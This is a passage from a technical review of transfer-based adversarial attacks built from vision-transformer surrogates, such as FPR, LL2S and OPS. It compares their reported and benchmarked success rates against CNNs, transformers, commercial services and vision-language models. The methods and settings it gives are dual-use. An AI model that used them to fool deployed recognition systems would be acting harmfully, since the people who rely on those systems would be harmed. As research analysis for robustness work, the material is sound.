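The published equations can't readily account for even that gain. At any given pixel, the weighting multiplies the fine gradient by the same positive number at every step. This changes the size of the momentum there but not its sign, and the update uses only the sign. Rescaling the gradients between steps could make a slight difference, but the code probably applies the weights in some other way. This objection doesn't apply to the gain from splitting the gradient.

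All five surrogates in the Season experiments are CNNs, so the results don't show that a ViT's perturbations should favour the background. But they are evidence against a general rule that attacks should focus on the surrogate's most important regions.

Other work supports the same idea but doesn't settle the question for ViTs. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, mask parts of the image so that the network has to use less distinctive regions, which improves transfer. NAMEA, the attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), uses areas outside the attention of several surrogates.

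Treating the object and the background differently may work better than choosing between them. Shu, Tu and Liu (2026) use a heatmap to separate the two, then resample and rescale the object and randomly mask frequencies in the background. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this combined attack beat their two single-transformation attacks by 15.9 and 19.7 points on average.

### Do attention weights measure importance?

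Most of these attacks don't use attention weights to locate important regions. "Attention" often refers to some other measure:

| Attack | Measure of importance | How the attack uses it |
|---|---|---|
| TESSER | Length of each token's vector | Scales token gradients |
| ATT | Features and gradients from a late layer | Decides which patches to drop |
| A-SAGE | LRP relevance | Lowers it for important patches and raises it for the rest |
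| ALDA | Grad-CAM heatmap | Guides look-ahead and altered copies |
| Season | Size of the input gradient | Directs fine detail to the background |

A-SAGE does use the attention weights in its entropy term, but only to spread them out.

The effect of an attention weight depends on the size of the value it multiplies. A patch with a weight of 0.88 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.088, while one with a weight of 0.12 and a value of 5 contributes 0.6. Guesmi and Shafique cite research by Kobayashi and colleagues on this point to justify using vector lengths. But a token's length alone ignores the attention weight, so it can be just as misleading as the weight alone.

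ViT-B/16 also computes 144 attention maps for each image, so there is no single map to follow. After the first block, every token contains information from other patches, so a high weight on a token isn't necessarily a high weight on its own patch. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier methods based on attention or Grad-CAM often gave noisy heatmaps for ViTs, so they chose LRP.

Heatmaps can also be poor evidence that an attack targets the right region. Guesmi and Shafique show that, after a TESSER attack, the Grad-CAM heatmap for the target model's wrong label still highlights the object. The heatmap shows which region supported the wrong label, but not which part of the perturbation caused the error.

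Covering patches one at a time would measure their importance more directly. A researcher could record how much covering each patch lowers the true class's probability in the surrogate and in the target, then check whether attacks transfer better on images where the two models depend on the same patches. A simpler experiment would test the guidance itself by shuffling the importance scores among the tokens and rerunning the attack. If TESSER did equally well with shuffled scores, its gains would have to come from the blur and the weaker gradients rather than from identifying the important tokens.

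## Does varying the transformer's forward pass help?

Nearly all the attacks described so far change the image, the loss or the gradient but leave the surrogate ViT's forward pass unchanged. Another group changes the forward pass, often randomly and differently at each step. One ViT then behaves like many slightly different ones, which keeps the perturbation from overfitting to a single fixed network.

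In the papers that introduced them, these attacks beat MI-FGSM on CNN targets by about 10 to 50 points. Extra computation explains little of this gain, because some of the attacks compute one gradient per step, as MI-FGSM does. It is harder to tell whether the gain comes from imitating many models, since several of the changes also weaken the gradient through attention.

### A classifier at every block

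A ViT's classifier normally reads the class token only after the last block. The token exists after every block, though, so Naseer and colleagues applied the ViT's own final normalisation and classifier, $g$, to each of them. For a ViT with blocks $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the classifier at block $k$ is

$$\mathcal{F}_k = g \circ f_k \circ \dots \circ f_1, \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

The attack turns a 12-block DeiT into 12 classifiers and raises their joint loss. This "self-ensemble" adds little computation because the deeper classifiers reuse the output of the shallower blocks.

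The early classifiers are poor, however, because training aligned only the last class token with $g$. In the DeiT models, the classifiers at blocks 1 to 6 have almost zero accuracy on ImageNet. Token refinement addresses this with a small module between each block and the classifier. The module puts the 196 patch tokens back into their 14 by 14 grid, runs a convolutional block over it and averages the result into one vector. It then passes the class token through a linear layer and adds the output to that vector. Naseer and colleagues froze the ViT and trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet, which took less than a day on one GPU.

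The table gives average success rates, in percent, on ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | With self-ensemble | With self-ensemble and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 48.9 | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| DeiT-S | 48.5 | 53.6 | 66.2 |
| DeiT-B | 48.3 | 58.7 | 74.5 |

Larger DeiTs transfer better with the self-ensemble but not with plain MI-FGSM. Naseer and colleagues also used MI-FGSM to attack all three DeiTs together, which averaged 66.5% on the same CNNs. Attacking DeiT-B alone, with refinement, averaged 8 points higher.

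The self-ensemble's gain may come from favouring short gradient paths, much as SGM and Virtual Dense Connection do, rather than from having many classifiers. The gradient from the classifier at block 4 passes through only four blocks to reach the image. Averaged over all 12 classifiers, the path is 6.5 blocks long, compared with 12 for the final classifier alone.

The refinement modules also contain convolutions, which might make the surrogate more like a CNN. With DeiT-B and momentum, refinement added 16 points on four CNNs and 9 on five transformers, although some transformer scores were already close to 100%. Without momentum, the gains were closer, at 17 and 14 points, so convolution is unlikely to be the main reason refinement helps.

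### Random weights on the attention map

Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), by Ren and colleagues, needs no training. It has two parts, which change the attention maps and the tokens.

They started from the observation that ViTs classify almost as well without some attention blocks. When they dropped a few blocks at random during an MI-FGSM attack, transfer improved, but dropping many made it worse. They concluded that some attention maps are redundant and encourage overfitting, but that removing them discards too much information.

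Attention Map Diversification (AMD) scrambles the maps instead. It multiplies every entry of the attention map $A$ by a random number and applies the softmax again:

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{i,j} \sim U(1-d,\, 1+d)$$

The multipliers are uniformly distributed between $1-d$ and $1+d$. With $d = 25$, the setting for ViT-B, they range from −24 to 26. AMD acts on five of the 12 blocks (0, 1, 4, 9 and 11).

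Ren and colleagues argue that AMD also weakens the gradient through the attention weights, which PNA blocks outright. The derivatives of the second softmax are

$$\frac{\partial A'_{i,m}}{\partial S_{i,n}} = \begin{cases} A'_{i,m}\,(1 - A'_{i,m}) & m = n \\ -A'_{i,m}\, A'_{i,n} & m \neq n \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } S = A \odot M$$

and these approach zero when every weight is close to 0 or 1. Take the class token that gives two patches weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Multipliers of 10 and −5 turn these into 8.8 and −0.6, and the softmax then gives 0.9999 and 0.0001. The derivative drops from about 0.11 to 0.0001. With multipliers of −10 and 5, the two patches change places.

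With 197 tokens, AMD probably flattens the attention in most rows rather than pushing it to extremes. If attention is spread evenly, each entry of $A$ is about 0.005, and the products lie between −0.12 and 0.13. The softmax turns them into weights between 0.0045 and 0.0057, so the map stays almost uniform. Even with the largest multiplier, a token must start with about a fifth of the attention to end up with half. The gradient through the weights still shrinks, because in an evenly spread row the second softmax passes on about 7% of it at a typical entry.

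One experiment suggests that this shrinking isn't the main benefit. Ren and colleagues applied several attacks to the same five blocks of ViT-B and averaged their success rates on the other models. MI-FGSM reached 50.9%, PNA 60.6%, TGR 63.2% and AMD 80.3%. PNA removes all of the gradient through the attention weights in those blocks, yet it improves on MI-FGSM by only a third as much as AMD does.

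AMD's further 20 points could come from its randomness or from the flatter map, which also changes how gradient flows back through the values. Replacing the five maps with a non-random uniform average would help separate these explanations. Randomness alone doesn't guarantee a large gain, since dropout at the same blocks raised MI-FGSM's average on CNNs only from 50.2% to 58.9%.

### Averaging embeddings over steps

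Momentum Token Embedding (MTE), the other part of FPR, acts on the output tokens of every attention layer and MLP. If $E_t$ is one such output at step $t$ of the attack, MTE replaces it with

$$\hat E_t = \eta\, \hat E_{t-1} + s\, E_t = s \sum_{i=1}^{t} \eta^{\,t-i} E_i$$

For ViT-B, $\eta = 0.3$ and $s = 0.8$, so the current embedding has a weight of 0.8, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.07. This memory is much shorter than that of the gradient momentum in the same attack, which keeps its usual decay factor of 1.

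MI-FGSM adds up gradients that are each computed on an actual image with an unaltered ViT. MTE mixes the features of several images and computes the gradient at the mixture, which may not match the features of any single image. The results can differ because the network isn't linear. Suppose a later unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, and its input is −1 at one step and 0.2 at the next. The gradients through it are 0 and 1, which add up to 1. With MTE, the unit's input at the second step is 0.24 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the gradient through it is 0.

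Ren and colleagues borrowed the idea from a method for training vision-language models on noisy data. They suggest that an adversarial image approaching a poor local maximum fills the surrogate's embeddings with misleading information, and that older embeddings dilute it. They don't measure this information directly.

MTE also scales gradients. The earlier embeddings are constants at the current step, so gradients flow only through the term $s E_t$, and every gradient through an attention layer or MLP is multiplied by $s$. If MTE acts before the residual addition, this is the same scaling that SGM applies with $\gamma = 0.8$. Running SGM with that value in the same experiment would show how much the memory of earlier embeddings adds beyond the scaling.

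### What each part of FPR adds

The table shows average success rates, in percent, with ViT-B as the surrogate. The targets are six CNNs and six other transformers.

| Attack | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TGR | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| GNS | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| AMD alone | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| MTE alone | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| FPR (AMD and MTE) | 83.8 | 84.7 |

Each part alone adds 28 or 29 points on CNNs, but together they add only 34, so most of the two gains overlap. Both parts may correct much the same fault in the surrogate's gradient. Ren and colleagues call the parts complementary, and the combination does beat either one alone.

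FPR's average gain over the best earlier backward-pass edit was up to 7.0 points, in a test with 13 target models. That figure comes from ViT-B, where FPR reached 84.3% and GNS 77.3% across the 12 models other than the surrogate. FPR's lead over its closest rival was 2.8 points with CaiT-S, 6.3 with PiT-T and 3.0 with DeiT-B. On the CNNs alone, the results were:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | TGR | GNS | FPR |
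|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50.2 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| CaiT-S | 58.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| PiT-T | 62.6 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 82.4 |
| DeiT-B | 66.8 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 87.9 |

Tuning may partly explain these leads. Ren and colleagues chose the blocks and three other settings for each surrogate but left the rival attacks at their defaults. The choice of blocks matters a great deal on ViT-B. With five random blocks, FPR averaged 70.7% on CNNs, 9 points below MTE alone, so applying AMD to the wrong blocks weakens the attack. Applied to all 12 blocks without MTE, AMD did worse than MI-FGSM. The recommended way to find good blocks is to start with one in every three to five and try their neighbours. An attacker would need other models to measure transfer during this search, and if those models are also the final targets, the result will look better than it should.

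Later experiments confirm FPR's gain over MI-FGSM but not its lead over TGR. When transferring attacks from ViT-B/16 to seven other models, Liu and colleagues found FPR 3 points behind TGR, while Wang and colleagues found it half a point ahead in their 2026 benchmark. Ren and colleagues also attacked two commercial image recognition services. FPR succeeded 86% of the time on one and 80% on the other, compared with 78% on both for TGR. They used only 50 images, so FPR led by four images on the first service and one on the second.

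### Exploiting redundancy

Liu and colleagues extended the idea to most parts of a ViT. They found that its ImageNet accuracy stayed high after they removed up to half of the patch tokens or attention weights, or 30–50% of the attention heads or MLP units. An attack can therefore disturb these parts at random and still get gradients from a network that classifies well. Their attack, listed as LL2S in the benchmark, combines five operations, which they first tested separately on ViT-B/16 with MI-FGSM.

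**Dropping attention weights.** A random mask $B$ of zeros and ones multiplies the attention scores before the softmax:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\left(q k^\top / \sqrt{D_h}\right) \odot B\right)$$

White-box success stayed high up to a drop ratio of about 0.4 and then declined. Success on other models rose and then fell, peaking at a different ratio for each target. Liu and colleagues conclude that moderate dropping concentrates the attack on fewer, more transferable features. However, the formula suggests that the mask tends to flatten the attention, as AMD does, because a score of zero doesn't remove a token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and dropping the first score gives both a weight of 0.5.

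**Permuting heads** means shuffling attention maps among the heads of a layer while leaving the values in place, so one head's map may weight another head's values. Shuffling more heads in more layers generally improved transfer, but transfer fell when the attack shuffled every head in each selected layer and selected half the layers on average.

**Adding clean tokens.** At each block, the attack appends some tokens from the unperturbed image, so the adversarial tokens share attention with clean ones. Transfer improved on most targets, with the best results at clean-token ratios of 0.3 to 0.5.

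**Thinning the MLP.** The attack runs several copies of each MLP, with different units switched off in each, and averages their outputs. A drop rate of 0.3 worked best, and transfer improved as the maximum number of copies rose from one to five. Liu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the diversity of the copies. But averaging more copies also brings the output closer to the full MLP's, so the improvement may just mean that a single copy is too noisy.

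**Learning robust tokens.** Adversarially trained models can be very good surrogates. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that MI-FGSM from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled four other networks 76.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% from an ordinary one. Adversarial training of a whole ViT is expensive, so Liu and colleagues train only a few extra tokens $z_r$, which they append to the sequence:

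$$\min_{z_r} \max_{\delta}\; J\left(f(x + \delta;\, z_r),\, y\right)$$

The attack can learn these tokens separately for each image or once on a small set of images. The table shows the average success rate (%) across all eight models, including the surrogate. MI-FGSM alone averaged 54.1%.

| Number of tokens | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for each image | 52.9 | 58.5 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
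| Learned once | 28.5 | 21.9 | 27.0 | 50.6 | 66.4 | 69.8 |

Using fewer than 200 shared tokens made the attack worse, and with 10 to 50 it barely worked. Using 400 tokens gave a gain of 14 to 16 points, but lengthened the sequence from 197 tokens to 597, so each attention map had about nine times as many entries.

### Choosing among the operations

At every step, LL2S draws a few operations for each block, using a table of probabilities with one row per block and one column per operation. It adjusts the probabilities by reinforcement learning, so that choices followed by a high surrogate loss become more likely.

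This reward is the surrogate's own loss, so the policy learns which operations make the ViT easiest to fool, and these often differ from the ones that produce transferable perturbations. The policy also has little data to learn from, since a ten-step attack supplies only ten loss values for a table of 48 entries (12 blocks by four operations, leaving out the robust tokens). Liu and colleagues don't compare the policy with a random choice of operations, so it may contribute little.

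The complete attack works well regardless. These are average success rates on four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), in percent:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PGN | LL2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.5 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
| PiT-B | 48.3 | 75.1 | 88.1 |
| Swin-T | 39.6 | 83.7 | 89.1 |

LL2S beats PGN, which doesn't alter the network, by 12 to 13 points when the surrogate is ViT-B/16 or PiT-B, but by only 5 when it is Swin-T. Swin-T is the weakest surrogate under MI-FGSM and the strongest under PGN and LL2S.

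### Several transformers at once

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies similar changes to four surrogates together: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a distilled DeiT-B. It makes three variants of each. One drops attention heads at random, another multiplies attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes the MLP's output with a shuffled copy of itself.

They set the strength of each change by Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by trial. Each trial attacks one variant and measures how often the perturbation fools the other three original surrogates on held-out images. This score is a better guide than the reward in LL2S because it measures transfer, and it requires no access to the real targets.

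The attack on each image then combines the 12 variants, running each one twice per step. It gives more weight to surrogates whose loss is low, so that no single model dominates. Its steps are three times the usual size. Combined with MI-FGSM, it fooled four ordinary CNNs an average of 94.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a plain average of the four surrogates.

The larger steps account for a good part of this. Cao and colleagues report these averages over four base attacks, in percent:

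| Added to the plain ensemble | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Reweighting | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| Larger steps | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Model variants | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Variants and reweighting | 95.7 | 81.0 |
| All three | 98.4 | 88.3 |

Tripling the step size alone adds 17 points on CNNs, more than half of what the variants add. The full attack beats SMER, the strongest earlier ensemble attack in the comparison, by 15.3 points on CNNs, but SMER used the usual step size. Without the larger steps, the lead would be about 8 points.

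### Varied surrogates or more gradients?

The usual explanation for all these results is that varied surrogates prevent overfitting. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) puts it in terms of two averages of the loss $\ell$:

$$L_E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(f(\theta_i; x), y\right), \qquad L_P = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\ell\left(f(\theta; x), y\right)\right]$$

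An ensemble attack raises $L_E$, the average loss over its $N$ surrogates, and transfers well if this also raises $L_P$, the average loss over all the models it might be used against. But variants of one ViT probably don't represent those models well, because they share nearly all their weights and none of them is a CNN.

These attacks might work simply because they average more gradients, which cancels noise, but that can't explain FPR, which computes only one gradient per step. Ren and colleagues also tested four attacks that average gradients over altered inputs, each using five copies of the image per step and ViT-B as the surrogate. The table gives average success rates on six CNNs, in percent.

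| Attack | Altered copies per step | Without FPR | With FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 50.2 | 83.8 |
| VMI-FGSM | 5 | 57.3 | 81.7 |
| BSR | 5 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| GRA | 5 | 68.3 | 85.3 |
| SIA | 5 | 69.1 | 90.4 |

FPR alone beats each averaging attack alone, and adding FPR to those attacks improves them by 17 to 24 points. Adding SIA's five copies to FPR improves it by less than 7 points.

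Computing more gradients from an unaltered network doesn't help much either. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) ran MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate for 300 steps instead of ten. The success rate against Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, while an attack that used the same 300 gradients over ten steps with varied inputs did much better.

The two explanations fit together if the gradients of $N$ variants average to

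$$\bar g = c + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Here $c$ is the part that also works on other models, $b$ is specific to the ViT but shared by all its variants, and $v_i$ is specific to one variant. Averaging removes only the $v_i$. Changing the forward pass may move some of the network-specific signal from $b$ into the $v_i$, where averaging can cancel it. FPR would benefit even with one gradient per step, since momentum sums gradients from ten different versions of the network.

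On this account, the kind of variation should matter more than the number of variants, and some evidence supports that. Cao and colleagues found little benefit in running each variant more than twice per step. Leaving out the MLP variant weakened their attack most, probably because the other two both alter attention. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) draws its surrogates from four groups. Halving the number of surrogates in one group made no significant difference, but removing more of them weakened the attack.

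Random variation can also shift the gradient, which could explain why transfer falls again when an attack drops too many attention weights. Jiang and Chen measured this effect for random resizing of the input. Resizing shifts the gradient on every surrogate, but reduces its variance only where the gradient was already noisy. It raised average attack success by 14.6 points when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 and lowered it by 10.3 points when the surrogate was an adversarially trained one. They present this mechanism only as a possible explanation. If it also applies inside the network, LL2S's robust tokens and random operations could partly counteract each other, and testing each separately wouldn't reveal this.

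MTE fits this account least well, because it uses no random variation and still gains 29 points on CNNs. The self-ensemble isn't random either. Both methods may favour short routes through the network, and AMD weakens the gradient through attention. Some of the benefit credited to varied surrogates could therefore come from rebalancing the gradient, as PNA, TGR and SGM do.

AMD could be used to measure how much of the gain comes from averaging over different versions of the network. The attack normally draws new random multipliers at every step. A researcher could instead draw them once per image and keep them for all ten steps, so that every step attacks the same altered network. If the success rate hardly changed, that network would be a better surrogate than the original. If it fell towards PNA's level, most of the gain would come from averaging. For attacks that compute several gradients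 per step, the comparison should also keep the number of gradients equal, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) does for attacks that transform the input.

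## Which methods work best across architectures?

Nearly every attack described so far did well in the paper that introduced it, but those papers used different targets, surrogates and competing attacks. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares the attacks on the same images and models. Among those designed for ViT surrogates, LL2S transfers best by a wide margin, both to CNNs and to other transformers. OPS, an attack that transforms the input image, transfers even better with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, though it needs far more computation.

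### The shared test

The benchmark uses 1,000 images, shrunk from 299 to 224 pixels a side. Each attack runs for ten steps with the usual perturbation budget, and attacks without their own update rule use MI-FGSM. The benchmark tests each attack on 13 models: the four CNNs and four transformers introduced earlier, and five defended models.

The table shows success rates, in percent, on the four CNNs with ViT as the surrogate.

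| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 47.3 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 |
| VDC | 51.6 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| TGR | 57.9 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 61.4 | 68.9 |
| ATT | 61.1 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 63.0 | 70.1 |
| FPR | 56.6 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| LL2S | 76.8 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 79.1 | 84.3 |

The order changes on the three other transformers. The last column is the benchmark's own average over all 13 models, including the surrogate and the defended models.

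| Attack | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Average of three | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 55.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 53.6 |
| VDC | 64.0 | 68.3 | 73.8 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| TGR | 61.3 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| ATT | 68.3 | 75.0 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| FPR | 54.6 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| LL2S | 80.6 | 84.1 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 75.6 |

LL2S leads the next best attack by 11 points on both the CNNs and the transformers. FPR comes second on the CNNs but only fifth on the transformers, where ATT is second. With 1,000 images, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about three points, so ATT's 1.1-point lead over TGR on the CNNs could be due to chance.

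The self-ensemble attack by Naseer and colleagues averages 69.2% on the CNNs and 53.1% on the transformers, but the comparison is less direct because it attacks a surrogate with its own trained modules. Another attack in the benchmark, which disturbs the patches and tokens that a transformer is most sensitive to, fools VGG-16 87.0% of the time but Swin only 8.4%, so testing it on VGG-16 alone would make it look like one of the best.

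The benchmark doesn't include plain MI-FGSM attacks generated on the ViT. The nearest baseline is Liu and colleagues' 49.5% average on the same four CNNs, measured with different images.

### How the authors' figures hold up

The benchmark does not reproduce VDC's reported gains of 7.2% on CNNs and 8.2% on transformers. VDC trails the older TGR by 5.0 points on the CNNs and matches it on the transformers.

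Ming and colleagues report that ATT improves on state-of-the-art attacks by 10.1% on average, but in the benchmark it leads TGR by only 2.2 points overall. The overall average understates ATT's lead on the three transformers, which is 6.4 points, because the lead is only 0.7 points on the defended models and 0.2 on the surrogate, where both attacks succeed almost every time. Excluding the surrogate and the defended models, the lead is still only 3.4 points.

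Other differences between the tests probably matter too. Ming and colleagues tuned ATT for each of four surrogates, whereas the benchmark uses only the ViT. Inception-v3 is the only ordinary CNN target in both tests. Their gain is also an average over a set of competing attacks, which would include some weaker than TGR.

FPR's ranking depends even more on the targets. It beats ATT by 3.1 points on the CNNs but trails it by 10.8 on the transformers, 0.5 on the defended models and 1.8 overall. Ren and colleagues did not compare FPR with ATT. Their 7-point gain was over GNS, which the benchmark does not include.

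Three groups have run TGR and FPR from the same kind of ViT surrogate. Their success rates on shared targets, in percent, show how much one method's results can vary.

| Attack | Tested by | VGG-16 | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | Ren and colleagues | 79.8 | 63.8 | 69.9 | 81.1 |
| TGR | Wang and colleagues | 80.3 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| TGR | Liu and colleagues | 72.5 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 74.5 |
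| FPR | Ren and colleagues | 87.6 | 73.0 | 78.3 | 88.5 |
| FPR | Wang and colleagues | 83.6 | 54.6 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| FPR | Liu and colleagues | 66.6 | 56.2 | 60.7 | 71.0 |

TGR's results differ by at most 6 points between the first two groups, but FPR loses 11 to 18 points on the transformers when other researchers run it. Since TGR's figures are fairly stable, easier images can't fully explain FPR's high scores in its own paper. FPR's settings are tuned to each surrogate, so different pretrained weights alone could make them less effective. None of the three papers tests this.

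LL2S's scores in the benchmark are within two points of those in its own paper on every shared target. But its lead over FPR on the four CNNs is 25 points in the paper and 11 in the benchmark, because FPR scored much lower in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Averages that include the surrogate are also a problem, because a white-box score of 100% adds almost 8 points to an average over 13 models, however the attack performs on the other 12. This does little harm if every attack is averaged the same way, but papers aren't always consistent. With PiT-B as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues list an average of 87.4% for LL2S, which excludes the surrogate, and 70.3% for TGR, which includes it. Without the surrogate, TGR averages 66.3%, so LL2S leads by 21 points rather than 17.

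### Does the attacker need a ViT?

The benchmark runs most of its attacks from ResNet-50, so it can also show what an attacker loses without a ViT surrogate. The table compares averages, in percent, over targets other than the two surrogates: VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 for the CNNs, and PiT, Visformer and Swin for the transformers.

| Attack | Surrogate | Three CNNs | Three transformers |
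|---|---|---|---|
| ATT | ViT | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| FPR | ViT | 78.6 | 64.2 |
| LL2S | ViT | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| BPA | ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 63.5 |
| MEF | ResNet-50 | 93.6 | 85.9 |
| L2T | ResNet-50 | 93.3 | 85.0 |
| BSR | ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 84.6 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 96.2 |

BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient, and L2T learns which transformations to combine. BSR, L2T and MEF all match LL2S on the transformers and beat it by about 7 points on the CNNs. OPS beats every ViT-specific attack on all six targets. With the same ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS fools the plain ViT 90.6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

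Another transformer wouldn't necessarily be a better surrogate for attacking ViT-B/16. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the LL2S attack fooled ViT-B/16 74.1% of the time with examples generated on PiT-B and 85.4% with examples generated on Swin-T.

OPS comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. At each step it draws $N_e$ samples of random noise $\delta_i$, and for each of them $N_p$ random transformations $o_{ij}$. It then averages the gradients:

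$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N_e N_p + 1}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} \nabla_x J\big(o_{ij}(x + \delta_i),\, y\big)\right)$$

The attack updates the momentum with the average in the usual way. Each transformation chains one to four basic operations, such as changing the brightness scale or resizing and padding the image. The attack samples noise from ranges of half to three times the perturbation budget. The noise can exceed the budget because the attack uses it only to compute gradients and never adds it to the finished image.

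Guo and colleagues treat a transformation followed by the surrogate as a new model close to the original. They argue that the targets are also close to the surrogate, so an attack that works on nearby models should transfer. But they measure the distance between two models by the difference in their average loss, so any two accurate classifiers are close, even if they misclassify different images for different reasons. The argument therefore doesn't show that a transformed ResNet behaves like a ViT, and the experiments are much better evidence for OPS than the theory.

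Most of OPS's advantage over the ViT-specific attacks comes from the attack itself rather than the surrogate. When Tao and colleagues ran OPS from ViT-B/16, its success rate averaged 94.0% on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, about 7 points above LL2S. Switching the surrogate to ResNet-50 adds another 5 points.

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can combine them. OPS and FPR could be combined, for example, since OPS changes the input and FPR changes the network. Adding FPR to SIA, another input transformation, raised average success on six transformers from 73.4% to 86.6%, in addition to the gain on CNNs described earlier. The benchmark leaves out combinations, so it doesn't show whether OPS would gain as much. An attacker with ample computation doesn't need a ViT surrogate, but adding a ViT-specific attack to a strong input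 transformation may still improve the results.

Liu and colleagues also tested their ViT-made adversarial images on four vision-language models (LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek), asking each model to choose one of 1,000 candidate labels for a picture. LL2S beat PGN, the runner-up, by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 9 points on the image classifiers. Its lead was 5.5 points on Qwen and 2.6 on InternVL, but averaged close to zero on the other two. Much of the benefit of its changes to the ViT seems to be lost on these larger models.

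### What the extra computation buys

FPR and the backward-pass edits compute about one gradient per step, or ten per image. OPS computes $10\,(N_e N_p + 1)$. Guo and colleagues attacked ViT from ResNet-18 with the same number of noise samples and transformations:

| Samples of each kind | Gradients per image | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 260 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 71.2 |
| 15 | 2,260 | 74.6 |
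| 20 | 4,010 | 75.3 |
| 25 | 6,260 | 75.0 |
| 30 | 9,010 | 76.3 |

The first fourfold increase in computation added 12.5 points, but the next ninefold increase added only 5.1. It made little difference whether the extra samples were noise or transformations.

Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't state how many samples the benchmark used for OPS. Eight other attacks appear in both papers, and their success on ViT is 4 to 25 points higher from ResNet-50 in the benchmark than from ResNet-18 in the other paper. OPS rises by 32 points, from 58.7% to 90.6%, more than any of the others. The benchmark may therefore have used a heavier setting than OPS's default of five samples, in which case OPS needed at least a hundred times as many gradients as FPR to achieve its lead.

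When attacks are limited to ten gradients each, the choice of surrogate matters more, and a surrogate from the target's own family works best. BPA needs no extra gradients. It changes a CNN's backward pass by replacing the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling, which are zero at many points, with smoother ones. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, BPA beats FPR by 13.5 points on the three CNNs and matches it on the transformers. ATT, with the ViT as the surrogate, beats both by 11 points on the transformers.

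OPS has no advantage when little extra computation is available either. Guo and colleagues found that, at equal running time, two older attacks, DIM and DEM, transferred better than OPS from ResNet-18 to ViT. DIM only resizes and pads the image at random, and DEM averages several such copies. With few samples, OPS often misses random resizing and padding, which is more effective than most of the other transformations it draws from.

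### When resizing the input backfires

Random resizing has become a default ingredient of transfer attacks, but as mentioned earlier, Jiang and Chen found that it helps an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate and weakens an adversarially trained one. These are their MI-FGSM success rates, in percent, on four ordinary targets:

| Surrogate | Resizing | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
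| Ordinary ResNet-50 | No | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Yes | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | No | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Yes | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |

Resizing adds 13 to 16 points with the ordinary surrogate but subtracts 5 to 16 points with the adversarially trained one. In a separate test, changing the size had about four times as much effect as the accompanying shift in position.

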